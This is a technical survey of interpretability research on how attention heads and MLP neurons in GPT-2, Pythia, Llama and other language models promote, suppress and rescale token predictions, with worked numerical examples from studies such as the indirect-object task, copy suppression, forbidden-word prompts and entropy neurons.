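*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 Small completes a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. Across 100,000 such prompts, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 between the two names. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the prompts. Its average probability was 49%, so most of the remaining probability went to words other than the two names.

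To find the heads that write the answer, the researchers replaced one head's output at a time with its output from a similar sentence with three unrelated names. They made each change only along the head's direct route to the logits. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, with layers and heads numbered from zero. Replacing the output of 9.9, 9.6 or 10.0 sharply reduced the right name's lead, so these heads normally add to it. Replacing the output of 10.7 or 11.10 sharply increased the lead, so these two normally subtract from it. Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *MURANO* and found that the same three heads had the strongest positive effects and the same two had the strongest negative ones.

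The positive heads, called name mover heads, copy the names they attend to. In the 2026 replication, heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 put 81%, 74% and 46% of their attention on the correct name. Wang and colleagues tested the copying by passing the vectors for single names through each head's OV circuit. For all three heads, the name was among the five tokens with the highest logits in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative heads also attend to Mary, but they lower that name's logit instead of raising it. When Wang and colleagues repeated the test on these heads with the sign of the OV circuit reversed, the name was in the top five in 98% of cases, compared with 12% for an average head.

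With invented numbers, the sum looks like this:

| Contribution | Mary | John | Mary minus John |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover heads | +6 | +1 | +5 |
| Negative heads | −3 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Everything else | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| **Total** | **+4** | **+0.5** | **+3.5** |

The negative heads also lower John, but they lower Mary more because they attend to her more.

#### How the model excludes John

The contrastive head in Adhikari's two-head name model directly lowers the wrong name's score. GPT-2 Small mostly excludes the wrong name earlier, by keeping the name mover heads from attending to it. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 attend to the second "John" and change the name mover heads' queries, which moves attention from the first "John" to "Mary". Wang and colleagues call these four S-inhibition heads, where S is the subject of the sentence. In the sum of direct contributions, their effect appears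 only as a larger contribution from the name mover heads.

The S-inhibition heads send two signals. One identifies the repeated name, and the other identifies the position where it first appeared. The researchers replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences, so that each signal could be correct, reversed or (for the name) random. The right name's lead was close to

$$2.31\,P + 0.99\,N$$

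where $P$ is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed. $N$ is 1, 0 or −1 if the name signal is correct, random or reversed.

| Position signal | Name signal | Measured lead | Lead from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Correct | Random | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| Correct | Reversed | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| Reversed | Correct | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| Reversed | Random | −1.96 | −2.31 |
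| Reversed | Reversed | −3.16 | −3.30 |

The position signal matters more than twice as much as the name signal. The formula's estimates are slightly too low in all six cases, by about 0.28 on average, so the right name probably also gets a small advantage that doesn't depend on either signal.

Because the model detects repetition, a second mention of Mary should make its predictions less accurate. When the researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, the average lead fell to 1.23 and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time.

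Later work supports the importance of the S-inhibition heads, with one exception. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) copied the outputs of small sets of heads from one prompt into another with a different answer. Three of the four S-inhibition heads were enough to reliably switch the model's preference, but no smaller set was. When Makou and colleagues changed the S-inhibition heads' effect on each name mover head's query, the lead fell for 9.9 and 10.0 but rose slightly for 9.6.

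The name mover heads are harder to test by removal because other heads compensate. In the 2026 replication, replacing the outputs of all three with averages left the lead almost unchanged (3.48 before and 3.52 after). Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that most of the compensating heads they could test already opposed the removed signal before the ablation.

### Copy suppression in head 10.7

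Heads that lower the right answer seem useless on the name task. Wang and colleagues guessed that they help the model hedge, which limits the loss when it is wrong. Callum McDougall and colleagues then examined head 10.7 on ordinary web text in *Copy Suppression*, which they posted in 2023 and published in 2024. They describe its main role in three steps, here for "All's fair in love and":

1. Earlier layers raise the logit of "love", a token that is already in the text.
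2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love", because its query at "and" reflects the prediction of "love".
3. The head's OV circuit writes a vector that points away from the unembedding vector of "love". This lowers the logit of "love" and makes "war" more likely.

On the name task, the name mover heads raise the logit for "Mary", so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers that logit, but not enough to change the answer. The head follows the same steps in text about passwords or prisons, so its behaviour on the name task isn't specific to names.

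The weights support the second and third steps. To test the second, the researchers used a token's unembedding vector as the head's query, to represent a prediction of that token. They used the first MLP layer's output for each token as the keys. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the predicted token got the highest attention score. The match was much weaker when the researchers used the first MLP layer's output for the query too. This suggests that the head isn't just looking for copies of the current token, which was a possible explanation because GPT-2 Small has tied embeddings.

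For the third step, the OV table has the negative diagonal described earlier. On real text, in 78% of the cases where the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten it lowered most. Many of the exceptions in the OV table are function words such as "of" and "the". The head also lowers related words. After "prisons", for example, it may lower "prison" even more than "prisons".

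#### How the researchers obtained 76.9%

McDougall and colleagues wanted to know how much of the head's effect these steps explain. They removed everything else the head does and measured how closely the model's predictions matched the original ones:

1. At each position, they ranked the tokens in the context by how strongly the model was already predicting them, according to the logit lens.
2. They kept what the head read from the top 5% of these tokens and replaced what it read from the others with averages.
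3. From each remaining contribution, they kept only the part that directly lowers the attended token.

The score compares this partial removal with a full one, in which the head's entire direct contribution becomes an average:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{partial}}}{D_{\text{full}}}$$

$D$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original predictions and the changed ones. For example, if $D$ were 0.100 for full removal and 0.0231 for partial removal, the score would be 76.9%. Head 10.7 got this score on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's training data. For the 1% of predictions that depended most on the head, the score was 88.1%.

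The 76.9% score isn't the share of tokens on which the head performs copy suppression, and it doesn't show that the researchers can predict how strongly the head will act. The partial removal keeps the head's real attention weights, so it doesn't test an explanation of how large those weights are. The score also covers only the head's direct contribution, though that accounts for most of the head's effect on the loss.

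Head 10.7 had the highest score of any head in the last three layers, but many of the others also scored above 50%, and most of them are not negative heads. Keeping the largest likely contributions apparently preserves much of what any late head does. The result also depends on the measure. The same partial removal preserved 82% of head 10.7's average effect on the loss, but only 45% when the researchers counted increases and decreases on individual tokens separately instead of letting them cancel.

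### Why lowering right answers can reduce the loss

Suppose earlier layers give a copied word 90% of the probability and one other word 10%, but the copied word is right only 60% of the time. A head that lowers the copied word's logit by about 1.8 would bring its probability down to 60%. The losses are:

| Probability of the copied word | Loss when the copy is right | Loss when it is wrong | Average loss |
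|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, without the head | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.98 |
| 60%, with the head | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.67 |

The head makes the prediction worse in 60% of cases, but it reduces the average loss because confident mistakes add so much to it. In the name task the copied name is always right, so researchers who study only that task see only cases where the head makes the prediction worse.

Head 10.7 shows the same pattern on web text. It worsened predictions almost as often as it improved them, but replacing its direct contribution with an average raised the loss by about 0.010, from about 3.03. Half of the benefit came from the 5% of predictions where the head helped most. In a sample of these predictions, 80% met the researchers' criteria for copy suppression.

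The head also makes GPT-2 Small better calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it gives are closer to how often it is right. Most late heads make the model's predictions more confident, while 10.7 spreads the probability more widely and reduces overconfidence more than any other head. (The paper also reports that removing the head's direct effect makes the model underconfident. This contradicts its other results and is probably a slip.)

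Better calibration may be a side effect rather than the reason training produced the head. McDougall and colleagues suggest two other possible reasons. Early layers may learn to copy too readily, in which case later heads can reduce the loss by correcting them. Or the head may cancel the direct path, which tends to predict the current token again in a model with tied embeddings. The second explanation can't be complete, because negative heads also appear in models without tied embeddings.

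*Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) tested GPT-2 Small on prompts containing a false statement that conflicts with a fact the model has learned, so that copying the false word gives the wrong answer. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 favoured the false word, while the negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, favoured the true answer. Removing both negative heads reduced the share of prompts answered with the true fact from 4.13% to 0.65%. The other heads that favoured the true answer also attended mainly to the false word, which suggests that they helped by lowering that word's score rather than by retrieving the fact.

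Similar heads exist in other models, but they may matter less in larger ones. McDougall and colleagues found them in Pythia models with up to about 6 billion parameters, but the heads were much weaker in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. On the name task, the Llama heads didn't divide into positive and negative groups.

### Copying develops before suppression

If suppression corrects excessive copying, copying should appear first in training. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) looked for this order in Pythia models, each of which was saved 154 times during training. They tested each saved version on the name task by comparing the logits of the two names.

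At first the models did about as well as chance. They then got worse, preferring the repeated name, before learning the right answer. At its lowest point, after 2,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model chose the right name only 31.7% of the time. The right name's average lead was −0.753 then and +3.790 by the end of training. The model's loss on ordinary text fell throughout this period. Nine other training runs of the same model, with different random seeds, starting weights or data order, showed the same dip.

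Despite this preference, the model usually didn't output the wrong name. At the lowest point, the repeated name had a probability of about 2.4% and the right name 1.2%, and some other token was the top prediction on nearly 99% of prompts.

#### The heads that copy the repeated name

Dahiya and Blondin looked for heads whose output made the model prefer the repeated name. They chose 21 of the 144 heads in the 160M model, using prompts separate from those in the final test. They then replaced each head's output with its average over prompts in which no name repeats. This increased the correct name's lead by 0.804. The increase was smaller in a 160M model they trained separately (+0.180), in the 410M model (+0.285) and in the 1B model (+0.381).

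A second experiment tested whether these heads copy a name or only respond to repetition. The researchers changed what the heads read at the first mention of the repeated name so that it carried the other name. In the 160M model, the logit of the repeated name fell by 2.0 and that of the substituted name rose by 2.3. The heads' contribution therefore follows the name they read, as copying requires.

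#### The head that suppresses it

In each fully trained model, the researchers then found the head that reduced the right name's lead the most when they replaced its output with an average. In the 160M model, this head gives 93% of its attention to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's logit. When the model's accuracy was at its lowest during training, the same head gave that mention less than 1% of its attention and barely lowered the name's logit. A thousand steps later, as accuracy recovered, the head's attention to that mention had risen to 85%.

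Dahiya and Blondin tested whether this change was enough to improve the early model by transplanting the fully trained head's weights into the model at its lowest point and leaving everything else unchanged. The table shows the results. The direct projection measures how strongly the fully trained head's output points towards the repeated name's logit, so a negative value means suppression.

| | 160M | 410M | 1B |
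|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the lowest point | 0.317 | 0.293 | 0.363 |
| Right name's lead at the lowest point | −0.753 | −0.702 | −0.543 |
| Lead after the transplant | +0.849 | +1.876 | +0.984 |
| Share of the total improvement recovered | 35% | 68% | 41% |
| Trained head's direct projection | −6.22 | −2.10 | −7.27 |
| Loss of final lead when an average replaces the head | 2.66 | 1.76 | 1.59 |

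The transplanted head reversed the wrong preference in all three models, but most of the improvement in two of them depended on other changes during training. Something besides suppression also separates the names at the end of training, since replacing the head in the fully trained 1B model left its accuracy at 99%.

The direct projections poorly predict how much each model depends on its head. The 1B model has the largest projection but the smallest loss of lead. The three projections aren't directly comparable because each model's residual stream has its own scale and other heads may compensate for the missing one.

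The Pythia heads lower the wrong name's score, while GPT-2 Small's negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the right name's score. Copying develops before suppression, as one would expect if suppression corrects copying, but the experiments don't show why copying comes first or that the Pythia heads work by the three steps of copy suppression. Dahiya and Blondin suggest that suppression may become useful only once the model copies the repeated name, or that the order may come from the training data. Changing the data or slowing the growth of copying during training could separate these explanations.

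The order may be more general than the particular heads. In two GPT-2 models trained at Stanford, the researchers found that the later suppressing head had almost no effect early in training, when information about repetition was already harmful. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found that the heads that first formed the induction circuit overlapped with the final ones by only about a third, and that some of the strongest early heads had almost stopped contributing by the end of training. An analysis of a finished model can therefore miss heads that shaped its predictions earlier in training.

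### Several weak contributions that agree on one answer

Comparing Mary with John doesn't explain why the model predicts a name rather than another kind of word. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) studied a similar problem, looking at both how a model finds the right kind of answer and how it finds the right one of that kind. They gave Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", where the answer is Italy.

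They found four kinds of contribution at the last position:

- Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise words connected with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads attend to "country of" and raise many countries, whatever the subject is.
- Mixed heads attend to both and do some of each.
- MLP layers raise many countries, without favouring the right one.

With invented numbers, the contributions add up like this:

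| Contribution | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| Relation heads | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Mixed heads | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| MLP layers | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| **Total** | **+8** | **+4** | **+4** |

The subject heads can't distinguish Italy from Rome, and the relation heads can't distinguish Italy from Spain. The model predicts Italy because it is the only word that all four contributions raise, so no component has to lower Rome or Spain.

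Every transformer adds its components' outputs, so Chughtai and colleagues define an additive solution more narrowly. It must have several components that each raise the right answer's score, favour meaningfully different sets of answers, and together favour the right answer more reliably than they do separately. Two identical heads that both raise the score of "Italy" wouldn't qualify. Chughtai and colleagues give the example of a model that tests whether a number is divisible by 6. One component adds 1 to "true" if the number is even, another adds 1 to "true" if it is divisible by 3, and a constant adds 1.5 to "false", so "true" wins, by 2 to 1.5, only when both conditions hold.

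To separate the types of head, the researchers split each head's direct contribution by the position it attended to. They called a head a subject head if its contribution to the right answer from the subject's tokens was over ten times its contribution from the relation's tokens, and a relation head if the reverse was true. Changing the outputs of the main relation heads didn't reduce performance on average, which supports the claim that these heads don't depend on the subject.

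The subject heads are further evidence that the parts work separately, because they raise the scores of facts about the subject that don't answer the prompt. When the prompt is about which country Michael Jordan is from, one of these heads still raises the score of "basketball". We wouldn't expect this if the model used the subject and the relation together in a single lookup.

The evidence comes from a small, hand-written set of facts that the model could already recall. The researchers found similar mechanisms in several other models, but preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. They don't know why training favours additive solutions, but suggest that several simple circuits may be easier to learn than one long one, and that small amounts of support for wrong answers do little harm once the right answer has a large lead.

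When a question has several right answers, the model also has to avoid repeating itself. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) found that language models promote all the answers to such a question and suppress the ones they have already given. Most attention heads contributed to both. Whether a head promotes or suppresses a token in these models therefore depends on the token as well as the head, and a model may not have separate groups of heads for recall and suppression.

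### Suppressing an answer that the prompt forbids

In the examples so far, models learned from ordinary text when to make a word less likely. A chat model may also have to do this because the user forbids the word. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, studied this in Llama-2-7b-chat, which is much larger than GPT-2 Small. Their prompts told the model to complete a fact truthfully but never to use a certain word. For example, a prompt could ask which state the Golden Gate Bridge is in and forbid either "California" or a wrong answer such as "Florida". Forbidding the right answer reduced its odds more than 1,000-fold compared with forbidding a wrong one.

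At the last position, the model's output is a sum of 1,057 components: the embedding, 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP layers. The researchers ran pairs of prompts that differed only in the forbidden word. They took one component's output from the prompt that forbade the right answer, substituted it into the sum for the other prompt, and measured the change in the right answer's log odds. They left the other components unchanged, so the change measures only that component's direct effect.

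The researchers ranked the components and then transferred them together, starting with the most suppressive. The top 35 (28 heads and 7 MLP layers) suppressed the right answer as much as the real instruction did. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of the model needed 36 and 34 components, respectively, although they have many more in total.

The total reduction in the odds of the forbidden answer, about 1,100-fold, comes from many small reductions. The most important head, 18.9, more than halved the odds by itself, while the twelfth-ranked component reduced them by only 13%. If all 35 components contributed equally, each would reduce the odds by about 18%.

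Transferring 35 components is enough to match the net effect, but more than 35 take part in producing it. Transferring more components increased the suppression further, until the last ones, which raise the forbidden word's score, brought it back to the real level.

The ten most important heads resemble copy suppression heads in some ways. They gave the forbidden word about 20% of their attention on average, compared with 0.9% for the other heads, and their OV circuits tended to lower the score of the attended token. They also attended to the forbidden word more when it was the right answer, as they would if the model's own prediction guided their attention. But the heads varied widely. The head ranked twelfth among all components gave the forbidden word only 0.04% of its attention, while a head outside the top 35 attended to it more and had a more suppressive OV circuit. The researchers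 couldn't fully explain the attention of even one of the ten heads.

The researchers did find a way to make the model suppress a word that the prompt hadn't forbidden. One of the heads tends to attend to "California" even when the prompt forbids another word. When the prompt forbade "floor", the model correctly answered "California" with a probability of 96.3%. When the researchers described the assistant as "from California" in the instructions, the probability fell to 17.7% and "San Francisco" became the top answer. Restoring only the top suppression head's original output made "California" the top answer again, at 37.3%.

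More recent studies suggest that lowering the unwanted word's score is only one way language models follow an instruction to avoid something. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that middle-layer attention sometimes lowers the scores of the answer that would be right without the negation, such as "Europe", and of related words. More often, attention builds a representation of the negated answer, which later layers turn into a prediction. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tested prompts that told a model to suppress a concept. Overall, heads attended to words for that concept slightly less than when a prompt only mentioned it, but a few heads in the middle layers attended more. In both studies, as in *Forbidden Facts*, averages over the whole model would hide the heads that respond most strongly to the instruction.

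## How MLP neurons promote, suppress and rescale

An MLP neuron's direct contribution to a token's logit is its activation times an amount fixed by its output weights, so those weights show which tokens' logits it raises or lowers. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) call the fixed amount the token's static score and the activation the dynamic coefficient.

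Suppose a neuron's scores are +2 for "1970", +2 for "1985", 0 for "the" and −1 for an opening bracket. Leaving out LayerNorm, its contributions at three activations are:

| Activation | 1970 | 1985 | the | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +6 | +6 | 0 | −3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.17 | −0.34 | −0.34 | 0 | +0.17 |

The activation function determines whether the last row can occur. ReLU turns every negative input into zero, so a ReLU neuron writes either its pattern or nothing. GPT-2 uses GELU, which multiplies an input $x$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The result is slightly negative for negative inputs, with a minimum of about −0.17 near $x = -0.75$. A GELU neuron can therefore write its pattern with the sign reversed, but only weakly.

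### Choosing the sign of a subtraction

A simple example is a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons, trained on two-digit subtraction. It reads a problem such as 46 − 16 = and predicts the sign of the answer before the number. Its developer found that almost all of the two signs' logits come from the MLP layer. Neurons that raise the minus logit mostly lower the plus logit, and vice versa. Across the neurons, the two signs' scores have a cosine similarity of about −0.86.

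The heads bring the two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to the equals sign. One head attends only to $a$, another only to $b$, and each of the other two favours one of them. The numbers enter a typical sign neuron with opposite slopes, so the neuron's input depends roughly on their difference. For one neuron, the input is

$$-0.024\,(a-b) + 0.126$$

For 46 − 16 this is −0.594, which ReLU turns into zero. For 16 − 46 it is 0.846, so the neuron is active.

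The biases make plus the default sign. When the developer set the embeddings of both numbers to zero, the logit for plus was 18.6 and the logit for minus was 6.2. Plus is correct for 50.5% of problems, since the model writes zero as +0.

The neuron in the formula becomes active when $a$ is still about 5 larger than $b$. This early start is useful because the neurons have to overcome a large lead. In a simplified version with invented slopes, plus starts at 20 and minus at 0. The sign neurons have a combined activation of $b - a + 5$, or zero if that is negative, and each unit moves both logits by 1.8:

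| $a - b$ | Activation | Plus | Minus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| 0 | 5 | 11.0 | 9.0 |
| −1 | 6 | 9.2 | 10.8 |
| −10 | 15 | −7.0 | 27.0 |

If the neurons stayed off until $b$ overtook $a$, they would have to reverse a lead of 20 in a single step.

The developer counted 270 neurons whose input depended noticeably on $a - b$. Zeroing them lowered accuracy on the sign from 98.5% to 12.7%, while zeroing the other 242 changed almost nothing. Replacing every neuron's input with a straight-line function of $a - b$ kept accuracy at 97.9%, which is good evidence for the account. But if the 270 neurons only overrode the default, zeroing them should have left accuracy near 50.5%, so some of them must also support plus or suppress other tokens.

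### Sets of related tokens

Language models have far more neurons and a far larger vocabulary than this. Geva and colleagues sampled ten neurons per layer from GPT-2 Small and from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. Graduate students looked at the 30 tokens that scored highest for each neuron and marked any pattern shared by at least four of them. For one GPT-2 neuron, these tokens included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". In GPT-2, 37% of the tokens fitted a pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors. In the Wikipedia model, 55% did, compared with 23% for random vectors.

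An intervention supports these readings. Geva and colleagues chose ten GPT-2 neurons that promote words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed their activations at 3. On prompts that tend to produce toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though perplexity on ordinary text rose from 21.7 to 25.3.

Geva and colleagues also asked whether MLP layers favor a token by raising its logit or by lowering the logits of competing tokens. In GPT-2 Medium, they examined the ten neurons that contributed most to each layer's output. When a layer moved the model's final prediction into first place, these neurons added 1.3 to its logit on average. When a layer pushed the leading token out of first place, they added 0.1 to that token's logit. They concluded that MLP layers mainly promote tokens, and that a leading token loses its place because the logits of other tokens rise.

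That conclusion depends on raw logits, and a token whose logit rises slightly can still lose ground to a rival whose logit rises more. The annotators also saw only the highest-scoring tokens, so they couldn't have noticed a neuron that lowers the scores of a set of related tokens. In the last two layers of GPT-2 Medium, some of the largest contributions to the leading token were strongly negative.

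### Removing the current token

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked at the lowest scores as well as the highest. They searched the OPT models, which use ReLU and range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, for neurons that detect particular tokens. A neuron qualified if a group of at most five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it was active at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens was present.

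The largest model has 5,351 such neurons, about 0.2% of its total. More than 80% of them suppress the tokens that activate them. One neuron detects forms of "school". It promotes "girl", "boy" and "district", which could plausibly come next, and suppresses "school" and "schools".

By removing some of the current token's identity from the residual stream, these neurons help turn a vector that represents the current token into one that predicts the next. In models with tied embeddings, they also counteract the direct path's tendency to repeat the current token. However, the neurons are in the first half of the network, so their scores describe only part of their effect, because later layers also read the residual stream they have changed.

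### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, classified neurons by the shape of their whole list of scores:

- A prediction neuron raises a small set of tokens and barely changes the rest. One raises numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years.
- A suppression neuron lowers a small set, such as tokens that contain an opening bracket.
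- A partition neuron divides most of the vocabulary in two. One raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't.

Prediction, suppression and partition neurons can be identified automatically from three statistics of their scores. Prediction and suppression neurons have high kurtosis because a few of their scores are extreme. Skew is positive for prediction neurons, whose extreme scores are high, and negative for suppression neurons, whose extreme scores are low. Partition neurons have high variance. Adding the same amount to every score changes none of these statistics, so this method avoids the problem with raw logits.

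In five GPT-2 Medium models trained from different random seeds, prediction neurons became more common after the middle layers, and suppression neurons suddenly became much more common at the very end of the network. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern, so tied embeddings don't explain it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore revised the earlier conclusion to say that late MLP layers both promote and suppress tokens.

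Suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token actually belongs to the set they suppress. The researchers guess that these neurons respond when such a token is likely but not certain, and reduce the model's confidence in it. Several prediction neurons would then raise the score of a year while several suppression neurons lowered it, and the sum would be a better estimate than any one neuron could give.

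Gurnee and colleagues found these kinds while looking for neurons that respond to the same inputs in all five models. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium do, and about 4% of those in GPT-2 Small. In the later layers, almost all of these shared neurons were prediction, suppression or partition neurons. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that shared neurons mostly stayed shared as training continued, especially in late layers. It also reports that setting the shared neurons to zero changed predictions much more than setting all the others to zero. This is surprising if the others are again more than 95% of the total, because it would mean that most MLP neurons are nearly dispensable.

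#### Newer models need the input weights too

Many newer models, including Llama and Qwen, use gated neurons, whose output weights don't fix the sign of their effect. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, explain that such a neuron reads the residual stream with two vectors and multiplies the results:

$$\text{activation} = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x)$$

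Swish resembles GELU. If the gate's input is 3, Swish gives about 2.9. This is multiplied by the other factor, so the activation is 5.7 if that factor is 2 and −5.7 if it is −2. The same neuron can therefore promote years strongly on one input and suppress them just as strongly on another.

Reversing the signs of both a gated neuron's $w_{\text{in}}$ and its output vector leaves its behaviour unchanged but turns positive skew into negative, so the skew test can't distinguish prediction from suppression in these neurons. Gerstner and Schütze instead measured the cosine similarity between $w_{\text{in}}$ and the output vector. In all 12 models they studied, the median was positive in the early and middle layers and negative at the end. Late neurons more often reduce a direction they detect, which fits the late rise of suppression in GPT-2 and Pythia.

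### Changing confidence without choosing a token

Some neurons in the last layers have long output vectors but almost no direct effect on the logits. Weight decay penalizes long vectors, so training would probably have shrunk them if they did nothing. Gurnee and colleagues suggested that these neurons act through the final LayerNorm, and called them entropy neurons, after entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is.

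*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) shows how entropy neurons rescale the logits. In GPT-2 Small, about 12 of the residual stream's 768 directions have almost no effect on the logits through the unembedding. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions. Their output enlarges the residual stream, so LayerNorm divides by a larger standard deviation and every logit shrinks.

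Suppose the residual stream has a standard deviation of 3, and a neuron adds a perpendicular vector whose entries have a standard deviation of 4. The new standard deviation is

$$\sigma' = \sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$$

so LayerNorm multiplies everything that was already there by 3/5. For three tokens, this gives:

| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
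| A | 4.0 | 86.7% | 2.4 | 71.8% |
| B | 2.0 | 11.7% | 1.2 | 21.6% |
| C | 0.0 | 1.6% | 0.0 | 6.5% |

The three tokens stay in the same order, but the entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.75. The loss rises from 0.14 to 0.33 if A is the correct token, and falls from 4.14 to 2.73 if C is. Because direct logit attribution freezes the LayerNorm scale, it would give this neuron a contribution of zero for all three tokens.

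The calculation leaves out LayerNorm's bias, which doesn't shrink because the model adds it after the division. Kobayashi and colleagues found that this bias favours common words in GPT-2 Small, so an entropy neuron can also tilt the prediction slightly towards those words.

A neuron that writes the opposite vector can cancel the enlargement and make the model more confident. Gurnee and colleagues found a pair of such opposing neurons in GPT-2 Medium, with output vectors at a cosine similarity of −0.886. They also saw cases in which higher activation of the entropy neuron lowered the entropy. This could happen when the residual stream already contains the opposite vector and the neuron's output cancels it.

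#### Finding and testing entropy neurons

Stolfo and colleagues searched the last layer of GPT-2 Small for neurons with long output vectors and unusually even effects on the logits, and studied six of the layer's 3,072 neurons, called entropy neurons. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average, once with the LayerNorm scale free to change and once with it fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the effect on the loss was about the same both times. For the entropy neurons, fixing the scale removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all. They also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

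These neurons are especially active when a text repeats itself and copying makes a model very confident. In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-2 Small the same 100 tokens of web text twice in a row. During the second copy, they fixed neuron 2378 in the last layer at its average activation from the first copy. The entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been making them much less confident. Forcing one induction head to attend only to the first token reduced the neuron's activation substantially, and doing the same to two more heads brought it close to its level during the first copy.

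A neuron can also shrink the output of one attention head rather than the whole residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in layer 4 of GPT-2 Medium that makes a head in layer 5 attend more to BOS. Heads usually read very little from BOS, so the head's output shrinks. When the researchers removed the neuron's effect on that head, the head attended less to BOS and its output grew.

### Token-frequency neurons

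Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that write directly to the logits and move predictions towards or away from overall token frequencies. They defined a direction across all the logits by taking the log of each token's frequency in the training text and subtracting the average. They then looked for last-layer neurons in Pythia-410M whose effect on the loss shrank when they held the logits constant along this direction. They studied five of these neurons in detail and found others in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1B, but give no overall count.

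In the earlier example, the common word makes up a tenth of all text and the rare word a ten-millionth, so their log frequencies differ by 13.8. A neuron that writes 0.1 times the frequency direction raises the log odds of the common word over the rare one by 1.38, which multiplies the odds by about 4. Writing −0.1 times the direction divides the odds by about 4.

Neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. This brings the model's predictions closer to the general token frequencies because, as Stolfo and colleagues explain, the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than they occur.

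### Tests of entropy neurons since 2024

Entropy neurons should do nothing in a model without LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues tested this on versions of GPT-2 that they had converted to work without it. Setting any of the three strongest entropy neurons to its average activation raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the converted model. The converted model was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86. The entropy neurons' loss of function may explain part of this drop, but Baroni and colleagues think the drop is too large for that to be the only cause.

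*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared Llama and Mistral models before and after instruction training. The entropy neurons were mostly the same before and after, with nearly the same weights. If instruction training changes a model's confidence, it probably does so through other parts of the model, or by changing when these neurons are active.

In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested whether entropy neurons suppress copying. They gave Phi-1.5, a model with about a billion parameters, a false statement followed by the start of the same statement, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They then replaced the activations of 12 selected neurons in the last layer with averages, which had a small effect. Of the answers that had followed the model's own knowledge, 0.4% switched to the false statement, compared with 0.2% when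 they replaced random neurons. Of the answers that had followed neither the model's knowledge nor the false statement, 2.5% switched, compared with 0.3% for random neurons.

In Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, the entropy neurons changed more answers than 91% and 92.5% of random sets did, so chance could easily account for those two results. The paper's statement that entropy neurons are "responsible for suppressing context copying" is too strong for these numbers. The models always gave their most probable token, and shrinking all logits equally can't change which token that is. Any changed answers therefore came from the neurons' small direct effects or from parts of the sum that LayerNorm doesn't rescale.

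Tighidet and colleagues found that in Llama-3-8B, the neurons that write in directions the unembedding maps close to zero have shorter output vectors than other neurons, so a long output vector isn't a reliable sign of an entropy neuron either.

### When the last MLP layer favours a forbidden word

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured whole MLP layers in a larger model that often uses a word it was told to avoid. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had to answer 2,500 questions in one word without using the most natural answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. It used the banned word in 5% of its answers when that word's probability without the ban was below 20%, and in 44% when it was at least 80%.

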